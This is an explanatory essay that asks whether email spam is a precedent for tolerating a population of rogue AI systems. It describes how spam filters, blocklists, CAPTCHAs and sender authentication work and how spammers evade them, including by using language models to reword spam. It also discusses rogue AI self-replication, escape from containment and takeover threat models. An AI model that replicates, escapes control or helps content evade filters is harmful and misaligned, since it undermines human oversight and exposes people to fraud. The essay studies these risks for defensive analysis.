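# Email spam as a precedent for living with a rogue AI population

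## What is the comparison between spam and rogue AI?

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email, including advertising, scams, phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money) and mail that carries malware. It made up 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Most email users still rarely have to think about spam, because receiving systems reject most of it or file it in a junk folder. Mail providers and employers pay for that protection every day. Spammers keep changing their methods, and neither side has defeated the other.

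A rogue AI is an AI that runs without the permission or control of any responsible person or organisation. A rogue AI population would be many such systems running at once, able to obtain the computing power and money they need to keep running or multiply. If one appeared, governments and companies would have to choose between trying to eliminate every system and limiting their number and the damage they do while tolerating the rest. Spam is a long-running and fairly well measured example of the second policy, which makes it a tempting precedent.

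### Why bulk email costs its sender almost nothing

Email travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from the early 1980s. Suppose someone at one university writes to a colleague at another. The writer's mail program sends the message to their university's outgoing server. That server looks up which machine accepts mail for the colleague's domain and connects to it. It then sends its own name, a return address, one or more recipients and the text. If the receiving server accepts the message, it puts it in the colleague's mailbox.

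The sender starts the exchange unasked, and in the original design the recipient has no say until the message has arrived. Early servers also accepted every statement in the exchange without checking it, so a sending machine could give any name and any return address. The "From" line that the reader sees is part of the transmitted text, and it did not even have to match the return address. Many early servers would also relay mail between strangers. This was sensible on a small research network, but it later let spammers send mail through other people's machines and conceal where it came from.

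The economics follow from the design. Paper junk mail costs its sender printing and postage for every item. With email, most of the cost of carrying, storing and reading the message falls on other people. If one message costs $c$ to send, a fraction $r$ of recipients buy, and each sale earns $v$, then mailing $N$ people brings in

$$N\,(rv - c)$$

and mailing pays whenever $rv$ exceeds $c$. Take invented but not absurd figures of 50 dollars per million messages and 25 dollars of profit per sale: two buyers in a million cover the cost, and a third is profit. The sender has no reason to choose recipients carefully and no reason to stop at any particular number. The formula also shows where defenders can push. Filters lower $r$ by keeping messages away from readers, identity checks and botnet takedowns raise $c$, and pressure on payment processing lowers $v$.

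### From one sales announcement to most of the world's email

The first known case of spam came in 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, announced a new machine to around 400 users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in some 6,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a system of public message boards. This was not email, but it made "spam" a common word for the practice. By 1995 bulk-mail software was on sale, so spammers no longer needed to know how to program.

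From 2003 spammers turned to botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by a remote operator. Botnets lowered $c$ further, since the owners of the infected machines paid for the electricity and the connection. They also sent spam from thousands of addresses with no history of abuse. In January 2004 Brightmail, which filtered mail for large internet providers, put spam at about 60% of email, up from 58% a month earlier, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*.

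The prediction in that headline came from Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, who told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." A news report of the time, CBS News' *Gates*, lists three methods he had in mind, all aimed at $c$. One was a puzzle that only a human sender could solve. Another was a computation that an ordinary sender wouldn't notice but that would ruin a mass mailer. Under the third, which Gates thought the most promising, recipients would set a sum that strangers had to put at risk, and would collect it if the message was spam.

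It was unclear from the start what Gates had promised. CBS News presented the forecast as "a spam-free world by 2006". A Microsoft spokesman gave Datamation a much weaker version, in which spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and become almost an afterthought.

When the two years were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported verdicts from people in the industry. Scott Chasin of MX Logic said the forecast had failed, although the firm's own figures showed spam falling from an average of 77% of email in 2004 to 68% in 2005. Chasin had some interest in the answer, since his firm sold email security. Payment for email had made no progress, and the competing schemes for verifying senders had little adoption. The independent analyst Maurene Caplan Grey disagreed with Chasin. She said spam had been solved because filters had made it manageable, and that it would never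 be eliminated.

### Suppression, elimination and eradication

Chasin and Grey disagreed more about what "solved" should mean than about the state of email. Public health has terms for this, and Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* reports definitions that a 1997 workshop drew up for infectious diseases. The table gives the three that matter here, using "suppression" for what Dowdle calls "control".

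| Term | Level reached | Area | Effort afterwards | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Low enough to be locally acceptable | Local | Must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination | Zero | A defined region | Must continue, to prevent a return | Measles, poliomyelitis |
| Eradication | Zero, permanently | The whole world | Can stop | Smallpox |

Dowdle also distinguishes eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it. Dowdle's example of eliminating a disease is neonatal tetanus. Nobody expects to remove the bacterium from the soil, but vaccination and clean deliveries can bring a country's cases to zero. Similarly, a country might stop rogue AIs from doing harm without stopping all of them from running.

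Spam is a case of suppression. The effort to control it never stops, and its level stays well above zero. It is also endemic, meaning always present at a roughly steady level. One person can keep spam out of a mailbox entirely by accepting mail only from known senders, but then loses every legitimate message from a stranger.

Spam does badly on all three of Dowdle's main indicators that a disease can be eradicated: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test sensitive and specific enough to find the infections that matter, and an agent that depends on humans, with no other reservoir to return from. A filter stops a message from reaching a reader but doesn't stop the sender from trying again. Detection is good but imperfect, and spammers can test their messages against it. Spam can also return wherever someone who wants money has a connected computer. Dowdle warns that a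 verdict of "not eradicable" can change overnight when new tools arrive, so we can claim only that nobody has eradicated spam or has a working method for doing so.

The definition of suppression depends heavily on the phrase "locally acceptable". Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and in 2006 the industry had no agreed way to do so. Chasin complained to CRN that the industry lacked "some kind of user satisfaction index".

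### What would count as a rogue AI population

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for the event that would start a rogue AI population. In this event, one or a few agents become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and the resulting population outlives the task that the operator set. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) define a member of the population more strictly, as an active AI system that can help add more members. A copy of a model's files on a stolen server does not count until it is running and able to contribute. A controller and its subagents count as one member when they act as one system. An existing system that the population recruits also counts, even though recruiting it involves no copying.

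The comparison is awkward under this rule because Kaspersky's figure counts spam messages, which normally don't produce further messages. A spammer or botnet is a closer counterpart to a rogue AI system, but the share of email that is spam is weak evidence of how many spammers or botnets exist.

No full example of a rogue AI population was known in autumn 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) says that AI agents had already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet might be only six to twelve months away. Sceptics in the same article object that the agents in the known incidents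 were working towards goals that humans had set. That objection matters for explaining the incidents, but it does not affect the definition used here, which depends on permission and control. Under this definition, an agent that still pursues a forgotten instruction on an unsupervised server is rogue.

### The argument under test

The case for treating spam as a precedent runs as follows.

1. Spam is automated and adaptive, and nobody can eradicate it.
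2. Layered controls have nevertheless made it tolerable.
3. A rogue AI population would resemble spam in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore suppression could suffice for a rogue AI population, and elimination would be unnecessary.

This version combines ideas from different writers. The idea that a threat can be solved without being eliminated comes from Grey's remark to CRN. Sourbut says present-day cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year and is still "largely manageable". The closest match is *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026 about agents that consist of a few small text files and use an outside model for reasoning. Such an agent can replicate by copying the files to a new server. The essay compares the threat to computer viruses, which waste money and time and erode trust but don't endanger civilisation.

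None of these writers draws the conclusion in step 4. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends stopping the replicators before they spread widely, and it describes an AI that can copy its own underlying model as a more severe danger, with a real risk of takeover.

The first premise is true of spam, which is "automated and adaptive", but software does the sending, and for most of spam's history people have done the adapting. A rogue AI would do both. The people behind spam can also sometimes be found, and they need somewhere to receive their money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a replicating population of agents as one with "no single off switch" and no owner. Controls that depend on reaching the person behind the spam may therefore not work on such a population.

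Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of spam. Grey was not bothered by messages about lottery winnings but worried about those that carried malicious code or led to phishing. These are still a problem. Kaspersky counted over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. Even when little spam reaches a mailbox, the few messages that get through can do real damage.

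Most of the dispute belongs to the third premise, and the most precise reason to doubt it comes from Crawley and Tanaka. They model a population whose members work together to break into computers and start new members there. Over one attempt, the expected change in the size of the population is

$$N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

Here $N$ is the number of members and $p(N)$ is the chance that their joint attempt succeeds. After a success, each member adds $\kappa$ new ones on average, and $\mu$ is the fraction of members lost in the meantime to shutdowns, expired credentials or exhausted budgets. A larger group can search more routes, so $p(N)$ rises with $N$. The population shrinks when $p(N)$ is below $\mu/\kappa$ and grows when it is above. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, so a laboratory that tested 16 would see the population decline.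 About 463 agents of the same kind reach 20%, and a larger group grows until resources run short. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy theory and do not claim to know where a real threshold lies.

The model has no equivalent of spam's long plateau, because a small population dies out and a large one takes off. A steady low level would be possible if the model included a trickle of new escapes from outside. With $\kappa$ at 1 and $\mu$ at 0.2, as in the worked example, an average of 1.6 new escapes per attempt would hold the population at 16, where losses would otherwise exceed additions by that amount. At about five per attempt, the low level disappears and the population climbs past the threshold, even though no single agent has become more capable. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that suppression of a cooperating population could work for a long time and then fail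 abruptly. Spam filtering is less prone to this kind of failure. A bad week for filters puts more junk in front of readers, but it makes the next week harder only to the extent that some of that junk carries malware that recruits more machines.

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* objects to the step from the premises to the conclusion, arguing that reducing the number of rogue AIs without eliminating them is about the worst available policy, because the survivors will be the ones the measure doesn't affect, as with bacteria and antibiotics. Defenders have put this kind of incomplete pressure on spammers for more than twenty years, mostly through filters, so the history of spam filtering is the natural place to look for such resistance.

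## How do content filters recognise spam, and how do spammers respond?

A content filter judges a message by what is in it, including its words, its links and the header lines that record its route. Graham (2002), a programmer, argued in *A Plan for Spam* that filters should target content because spammers can get round other barriers but always have to deliver a message. Graham also worried that spam would become resistant, because most earlier techniques had worked like pesticides, killing the weak strains and leaving the hardy ones. Graham hoped a statistical filter would avoid this problem because people could keep retraining it on new spam.

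### From sorted mail to a single number

Early filters were lists of hand-written rules. Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules, and one that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and 1.2% of the legitimate mail. Stricter rules caught more spam but also more legitimate mail.

A statistical filter replaces the rules with counts. It starts from two piles of mail that someone has already sorted, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. Graham's piles held about 4,000 messages each. The software splits every message into words and word-like fragments, and counts how often each occurs in each pile. If a word occurs $b$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $n_g$ legitimate ones, its score is

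$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

Graham's formula doubles a word's count in legitimate mail to bias the filter towards letting mail through. A word that occurs 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 legitimate ones therefore scores 0.91 instead of 0.95. Graham also kept every score between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could decide the result. Counting words revealed evidence that nobody would have thought to write a rule for, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

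When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1-p_i)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, with two simplifications. It assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that words occur independently of one another. The second assumption is false, since words such as "special" and "offers" tend to appear together, and it is why this kind of filter is called "naive Bayes". The error makes the filter's probabilities too extreme, but the filter still usually classifies mail correctly.

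Suppose a message contains three words with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. The product of the scores is 0.1881 and the product of their complements is 0.0004, so $P$ is 0.1881/0.1885, or about 0.998. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so this message goes to the junk folder.

Now the spammer adds two innocent words that score 0.05 each. $P$ falls to about 0.57, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. $P$ falls this far because each word multiplies the odds of spam by $p/(1-p)$. The original three words make the odds about 470 to 1, and each added word divides them by 19, which leaves 1.3 to 1.

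Padding is harder with real spam than in this example. A typical spam message in Graham's collection had more than fifteen words at 0.99, so an added word at 0.05 would not be among the fifteen the filter counts. One message that did get through happened to mention the programming languages Perl and Python and the name Morris, which belonged to a friend of Graham's. Almost anyone else's filter would probably have caught it. Graham therefore wanted every user to have a personal filter, so that spammers could not tune one message to beat them all.

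Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives (legitimate messages treated as spam), though it was trained and tested on one person's mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had tried the idea four years earlier in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), training a filter on 1,538 messages and testing it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk. When they added some hand-picked phrases and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", it caught 98.3% and misfiled no legitimate mail.

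The filter did less well on all the mail that one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories about "hype" in the search engine business, and the third was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". This test is a better guide to everyday use than tests on saved mail folders, which leave out the legitimate messages that people read and delete.

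### Why filters let some spam through on purpose

Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if the filter put the probability of junk above 99.9%. They chose such a high bar because losing a real message usually does much more harm than seeing an unwanted one. Suppose a false positive is $k$ times as bad as a missed spam message. Blocking a message then carries an expected cost of $k(1-P)$ and delivering it carries an expected cost of $P$, so blocking is the better choice only when

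$$P > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a $k$ of 9, which fits his remark that missing legitimate mail is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. The 99.9% threshold corresponds to a $k$ of 999.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports how much more spam gets through when a filter is set to avoid misfiling legitimate mail. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. When the filter treated a false positive as 10 times as bad as a miss, it missed 94 spam messages and misfiled 2 legitimate ones. At 100 times, it missed 124 and misfiled 1. At 1,000 times, it missed 165 and still misfiled 1. The first increase let through 30 more spam messages to avoid one false positive, and the second let through another 41 without avoiding any more.

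Better filters make false positives worse in one respect, as Graham pointed out. When nearly everything in the junk folder is junk, people stop checking it and miss any legitimate message the filter put there by mistake.

So filters tolerate some spam by design, which makes sense as long as a missed spam message does little harm. With rogue AI, a miss could easily do more harm than a false alarm. If missing a rogue system did 1,000 times as much harm as shutting down a legitimate one by mistake, $k$ would be 1/1,000, and by the same formula defenders would act on anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being rogue. They would then shut down a great many legitimate systems. Email filters already face some of this problem with phishing and malware, which can do serious harm when missed.

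### How spammers write around the filter

Spammers began by disguising the words that filters looked for, such as by writing "Viagra" as "vi@gra". This got past fixed word lists, but it made spam easier for a statistical filter to detect after retraining, because almost no legitimate message contains "vi@gra". Other spammers put the sales pitch into a picture, where filters that counted words couldn't read it. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers then distorted the images to make the text harder for the software to read.

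Padding stayed effective for longer. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well it worked against two filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its word weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

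Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 or more of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked better, and anyone can compile a list of them from public text. With the best list for each filter, 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 did the same for the maximum entropy filter.

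A spammer with an account on the mail service can do better by sending test messages to it. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes a word at a time until two versions differ by a single word but only one is blocked. The spammer then adds each word in the dictionary in turn to the version that is only just blocked, and keeps any word that gets it accepted. After about 3,000 to 4,300 tests, the spammer needed only 59 added words against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. With more than 60,000 tests, the numbers fell to 29 and 9. Maximum entropy was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat for a spammer who could test it.

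Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. Their strongest attacks got 87% of previously blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and nearly all of it past a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on a sample of the padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This works only if defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" they can.

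Spammers can also exploit retraining. When a filter is retrained on spam padded with innocent words, it raises those words' spam scores and becomes more likely to flag legitimate messages that use them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which a filter poisoned this way produced more false positives.

Dalvi and colleagues tried to anticipate the padding. They treated filtering as a game in which the spammer knows exactly how the filter works and can add up to 20 words to each message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the words were added and all of them afterwards. For each incoming message, their improved filter works out which spam messages could have been disguised to look like it, and counts the probabilities of those messages towards blocking it. This filter missed 93, with no false positives. When the spammer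 replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. Real spammers and filter designers know much less about each other's methods than the players in this game do, so the exact numbers won't carry over.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game between spammers and a filter for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers overused a set of innocent words, and the retrained filter began treating those words as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped them, later retraining made the filter treat them as innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels.

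Spammers' adaptation to filters is a form of resistance, but a much weaker one than bacteria acquire against an antibiotic. A trick that beats the filter loses its value once enough spammers use it, and the defenders' next update applies to everyone's mail. Partial suppression did not produce spam that filters could no longer catch. But this depended on defenders obtaining the spam they had missed, which is easy with email because every missed message reaches someone who can complain. If a rogue AI evaded detection, there might be no such recipient to report it.

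### When spammers vote

Large mail services collect these complaints through "spam" and "not spam" buttons, but few people use them. At Yahoo, which ran one of the largest webmail services, only 6% of sampled users had ever marked a message as spam. Most people never sort enough mail to train the personal filters Graham proposed. Providers instead pool the labels from all users, so a small minority shapes everybody's filter.

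That gave spammers a reason to fake votes. A spammer can open accounts, send spam to them and vote that it is "not spam". Yahoo found that 63% of its "not spam" votes came from users who had never cast a "spam" vote. Some of those users were surely honest people who voted only to rescue misfiled messages, so the figure doesn't measure fraud. But Yahoo also found 1.1 million sleeper accounts, which lie unused until their owner needs them. A provider can reduce the damage by giving less weight to voters with no record of good judgement, but it then has to filter voters as well as mail.

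### Have language models broken content filtering?

Graham predicted that filters would force spammers to write bland messages that resembled ordinary mail, and that such messages would sell badly. Large language models have made it easy to write ordinary-looking mail that still sells.

Spammers now use AI to write email. For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago used software to detect AI-written text in unsolicited and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether AI wrote a given message, so they measured the software's false alarm rate on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost all of it written by people. By April 2025, the software classified 51% of spam as AI-written. The share was 14% for business email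 compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Both shares were rising, so they are probably higher today.

The study is much less informative about evasion, because it covers only mail that Barracuda's systems had already caught and so can't show how much AI-written spam they missed. AI-written messages had fewer grammatical errors and a more formal tone than messages written by people, but conveyed no more urgency. Barracuda thinks the better grammar and more formal tone probably help messages get past filters. Some AI-written messages were reworded copies of one another, which suggests that spammers were testing which versions got through. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that one of the researchers, Asaf Cidon of Columbia, was not worried as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

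Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, took spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, had correctly blocked. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make the text less aggressive and less spam-like, then sent it through the filter again. With the original headers in place, 9.4% of the reworded messages got through, compared with 0.4% when suspicious words were swapped for milder ones. With most of the header lines removed, 73.7% of the reworded messages got through, but without those lines SpamAssassin had missed 91% of the spam even before any rewording. Rewording with a language model therefore helps spam get through, but it can't change the evidence in the headers of where a message came from. Josten and Weis also warn that their spam was almost 20 years old and that they tested only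 one filter, in its default configuration.

The rewording cost 0.17 cents per message. At that price, writing a different text for each of a million recipients would cost 1,700 dollars, far more than the few dozen dollars of profit a spammer expects per million. Writing one new version and sending it to thousands of people costs next to nothing per copy. Model makers can block such requests, and GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, refused nearly 95% of the same ones. Refusals do little to stop a spammer who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

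*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial product Proofpoint and several language models acting as filters all did worse on phishing messages that a language model had reworded. The old trick of padding spam with innocent words also works on newer filters. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), filters built on the early language models BERT and GPT-2 missed roughly 27% to 53% of spam when innocent words followed the first sentence.

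A language model can also increase a spammer's earnings without getting more mail past filters, by writing messages that persuade more of the people they reach. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model wrote to each of 7,700 people using personal details it had found on the web. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing.

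Defenders can use language models too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails and produced no false positives. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the false-positive rate, which matters most to a mail provider, is low enough. Even if all 381 messages had been legitimate, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, which would be intolerable for a service with a billion users. Better models won't remove every difficulty either. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that recent models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were good at spotting phishing but struggled to separate spam from valid mail, because that boundary is subjective and one person may want a newsletter that another considers spam.

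The internet company Cloudflare uses language models mainly to find what its existing filters miss. According to Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026), the models sort millions of unwanted messages into types, and engineers use the sorted messages to train a specialised filter for a type that is getting through. The engineers first targeted phishing that poses as an ordinary sales approach. Customers reported an average of 965 missed messages of this type per day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the next quarter, and in early 2026 the number fell by two-thirds. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and the number of reports also depends on how much phishing criminals send and how often customers bother to report it. Still, one would expect reports to rise if criminals' use of language models had made filters ineffective, and they fell.

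### What Gmail's 99.9% leaves out

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives no method, date or false-positive rate for this figure. Google doesn't explain how it counts missed spam that nobody reports, or whether its definition of spam includes unwanted marketing from a shop that the recipient once used.

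Google was more forthcoming in 2015, when it said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder (Van Allen, 2015, *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*). The first figure is the share of inbox mail that is spam, not the share of spam that Gmail fails to block, although the article's headline equates them. At a rate of 0.05%, somebody who receives 50 wanted messages a day would lose one about every 40 days.

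Google's claimed blocking rate has also stayed the same while the filter changed. In CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019), Google again put the rate at over 99.9%, having just begun to catch close to 100 million more messages a day. That is 0.7% of the roughly 14 billion messages a day implied by Google's current figure of nearly 10 million blocked a minute. If the volume was similar in 2019 and the extra messages had been reaching inboxes, the earlier rate was nearer 99.2%. Perhaps the volume was much larger then, or perhaps Google uses a counting method it hasn't explained. The 99.9% also covers all of Gmail's defences, including its checks on who sent a message and from where, so it can't show how much of the spam the content filter catches.

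## How do sender reputation and authentication limit spam?

Checks on the sender usually come before any content filter, because they use fewer of the receiver's resources and are harder for a spammer to evade. For example, the operators of the Cutwail botnet ran the free filter SpamAssassin on their own control servers, so a customer could adjust a message until it passed. The infected computers that sent the mail also checked whether they were on public lists of spam sources, but once a computer was listed, the only good remedy was to use another one. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes both practices, based on access that hosting companies gave to 16 of the botnet's servers.

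A spammer can invent a name and a return address, but faking the sending machine's numerical internet address (IP address) is very hard. The sending and receiving machines have to exchange several packets before any mail moves, and replies to a false address would go to some other machine. The receiving server therefore has a reliable IP address for the sender before it accepts any of the message.

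### Refusing mail before reading it

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses or domains from which receivers refuse or distrust mail. Most receivers consult blocklists through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into numerical addresses. When a machine at 192.0.2.25 connects to a mail server that uses the blocklist list.example, the server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's name, and looks up 25.2.0.192.list.example. If the address is on the list, DNS returns a code such as 127.0.0.2, and the server refuses the mail and ends the exchange. If not, the lookup finds no such name, and the exchange continues.

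The lookup takes two small packets, and the server can reuse the answer the next time the same address connects. A content filter has to receive, store and analyse every message, including repeated copies from the same infected computer.

Paul Vixie, the longtime maintainer of the most widely used DNS software, started the first well-known shared blocklist, the Realtime Blackhole List, in 1997. Subscribing networks at first dropped all traffic from the listed addresses. A later version let mail servers check the list through DNS. Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998, and it became the best-known publisher of blocklists, with separate lists for known spam operations and infected computers. Other lists covered servers that relayed mail between strangers, which gave the servers' owners a strong reason to stop relaying it.

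In 2011 Yahoo used blocklists to reject about 80% of incoming mail, so its content filters had to examine only the rest.

Blocklists were fairly quick to catch Cutwail's machines too. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 12.8% of them on at least one list an hour after they came online, 46.4% after three hours, 75.3% after six and 90% after about 18. But the machines working for Cutwail's most productive customer averaged about 342,000 messages a day each. At that rate, a machine would send about 43,000 messages in its first three hours, and more than half of Cutwail's machines were still on no list at that point.

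Cutwail's own records show how much this delay helped it. The botnet tried to send 1.7 trillion messages, and receiving servers accepted 30% of them. Nonexistent addresses caused more than half of the failures. Blocklisting caused 16.9% of them, so it stopped about 12% of all attempts. That is much lower than Yahoo's 80%, probably because Cutwail kept adding new machines and because many receivers used no blocklist or used one only to sort mail into the junk folder.

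### New addresses, and limits on home computers

Stone-Gross and colleagues found that an average of 121,000 internet addresses were active in the Cutwail botnet each day, but they counted 2.5 million over the whole period they studied. Some of the additional addresses belonged to newly infected computers. Others belonged to computers that were already infected but had changed address, because internet providers often reassign home customers' addresses. An infected computer that changes address leaves its bad record behind, and the next customer to receive the old address may inherit that record.

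During the 2000s many internet providers blocked home connections to port 25, the numbered channel on which mail servers accept mail from one another. This worked better than listing each address after it sent spam. Home computers almost never need to deliver mail straight to a stranger's mail server, because mail programs send outgoing messages through the user's own mail service. Customers logged in to that service with a password, usually on port 587. An infected computer then had to send its spam through a server whose owner could count the messages and cut the computer off.

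Spamhaus extended the idea to receivers with its Policy Block List, which covers ranges of addresses that should never deliver mail directly. Providers supply many of the ranges. A receiver that uses this list can refuse mail from a newly infected home computer on its first attempt, without any evidence against that machine.

These limits worked only where somebody applied them. In 2010, 38% of Cutwail's machines were in India, which Stone-Gross and colleagues think may reflect the low price of infected computers there. The botnet could also use stolen passwords to send spam through legitimate mail servers with good reputations. Its operators kept this option for "high-quality" campaigns.

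Blocking a whole category of senders does little harm when few legitimate senders belong to it. There may be no such category for rogue AI. A rogue system on a rented server may look much like the legitimate AI agents running beside it, and if it used stolen credentials, it would also inherit their owner's good reputation.

### What a CAPTCHA costs a spammer

Spammers also exploited the reputation of free webmail providers. Few receivers can block Gmail or Yahoo outright without losing too much legitimate mail, so spam from an account there gets past most address blocklists. The providers responded with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles, such as reading distorted text, that people could solve easily and software at the time mostly could not.

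Spammers then paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this market both as customers and as hired workers in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). Advertised wages reached $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 but had fallen to $1 by mid-2009, as employers switched from workers in Eastern Europe to cheaper ones in Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Most services returned correct answers 86% to 89% of the time, typically within 10 to 20 seconds. The security company F5 later tried the work and earned about 40 cents per thousand, or less than two dollars for an eight-hour day, as it reports in *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*.

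Solving CAPTCHAs with software was less attractive than paying people to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time. It would have to attempt more than 65 million CAPTCHAs before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand, and websites could change the puzzle long before then. The defender made new variants and the attacker had to recognise them, which is the reverse of most computer security. AI can now read many of these puzzles, so defenders have largely lost this advantage.

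CAPTCHAs made spammers pay for each account, though they did not keep spammers out. If solving one costs $s$ and the account sends $M$ messages before the provider closes it, the cost of each message rises by $s/M$. Motoyama and colleagues took $s$ to be a tenth of a cent and the revenue from one spam message to be about a thousandth of a cent, so an account broke even after about 100 messages. They warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different kind of spam. Whatever the true figure, a provider that closes accounts before they break even makes spamming unprofitable, even if every spammer can solve the puzzle.

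As CAPTCHA solving gets cheaper, the provider has to close spammers' accounts sooner or add a check that costs more to pass. Google began to require confirmation by text message in some cases, such as when someone opened several accounts from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues report informally that Gmail accounts had sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market and then became hard to find at any price.

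This kind of defence works only against attackers who want a profit from each account. A charge of a tenth of a cent, or even several dollars, would hardly deter a rogue AI that needed only a handful of accounts to rent computing power.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Senders are hard to judge by IP address, because many share one server and a sender can move to another. A domain name such as bank.example stays with its owner, but its reputation was of little use until receivers could check who was using the name. Three standards now let receivers do this, each by checking something different.

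The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a receiver check whether a domain's owner has authorised the machine sending a message. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) explains that the owner publishes a list of the machines that may use the domain's name. When a message arrives with a return address at bank.example, the receiver fetches the bank's list from DNS and looks for the connecting machine on it. A match proves that the bank authorised that machine, but SPF doesn't check the "From" line that the reader sees. A criminal can therefore pass SPF with a return address at their own domain and still write "From: security@bank.example". Some legitimate mail also fails SPF. If a university forwards the bank's message to a former student, the message now comes from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list.

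DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature to each message. The sending server uses a secret key to compute the signature from the text and some of the header lines, and includes the name of the signing domain. The receiver fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. The signature survives simple forwarding because it doesn't depend on which machine delivers the mail. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the "From" line. A spammer can also get one message signed through an account at a respectable provider and then send the signed copy to a million people.

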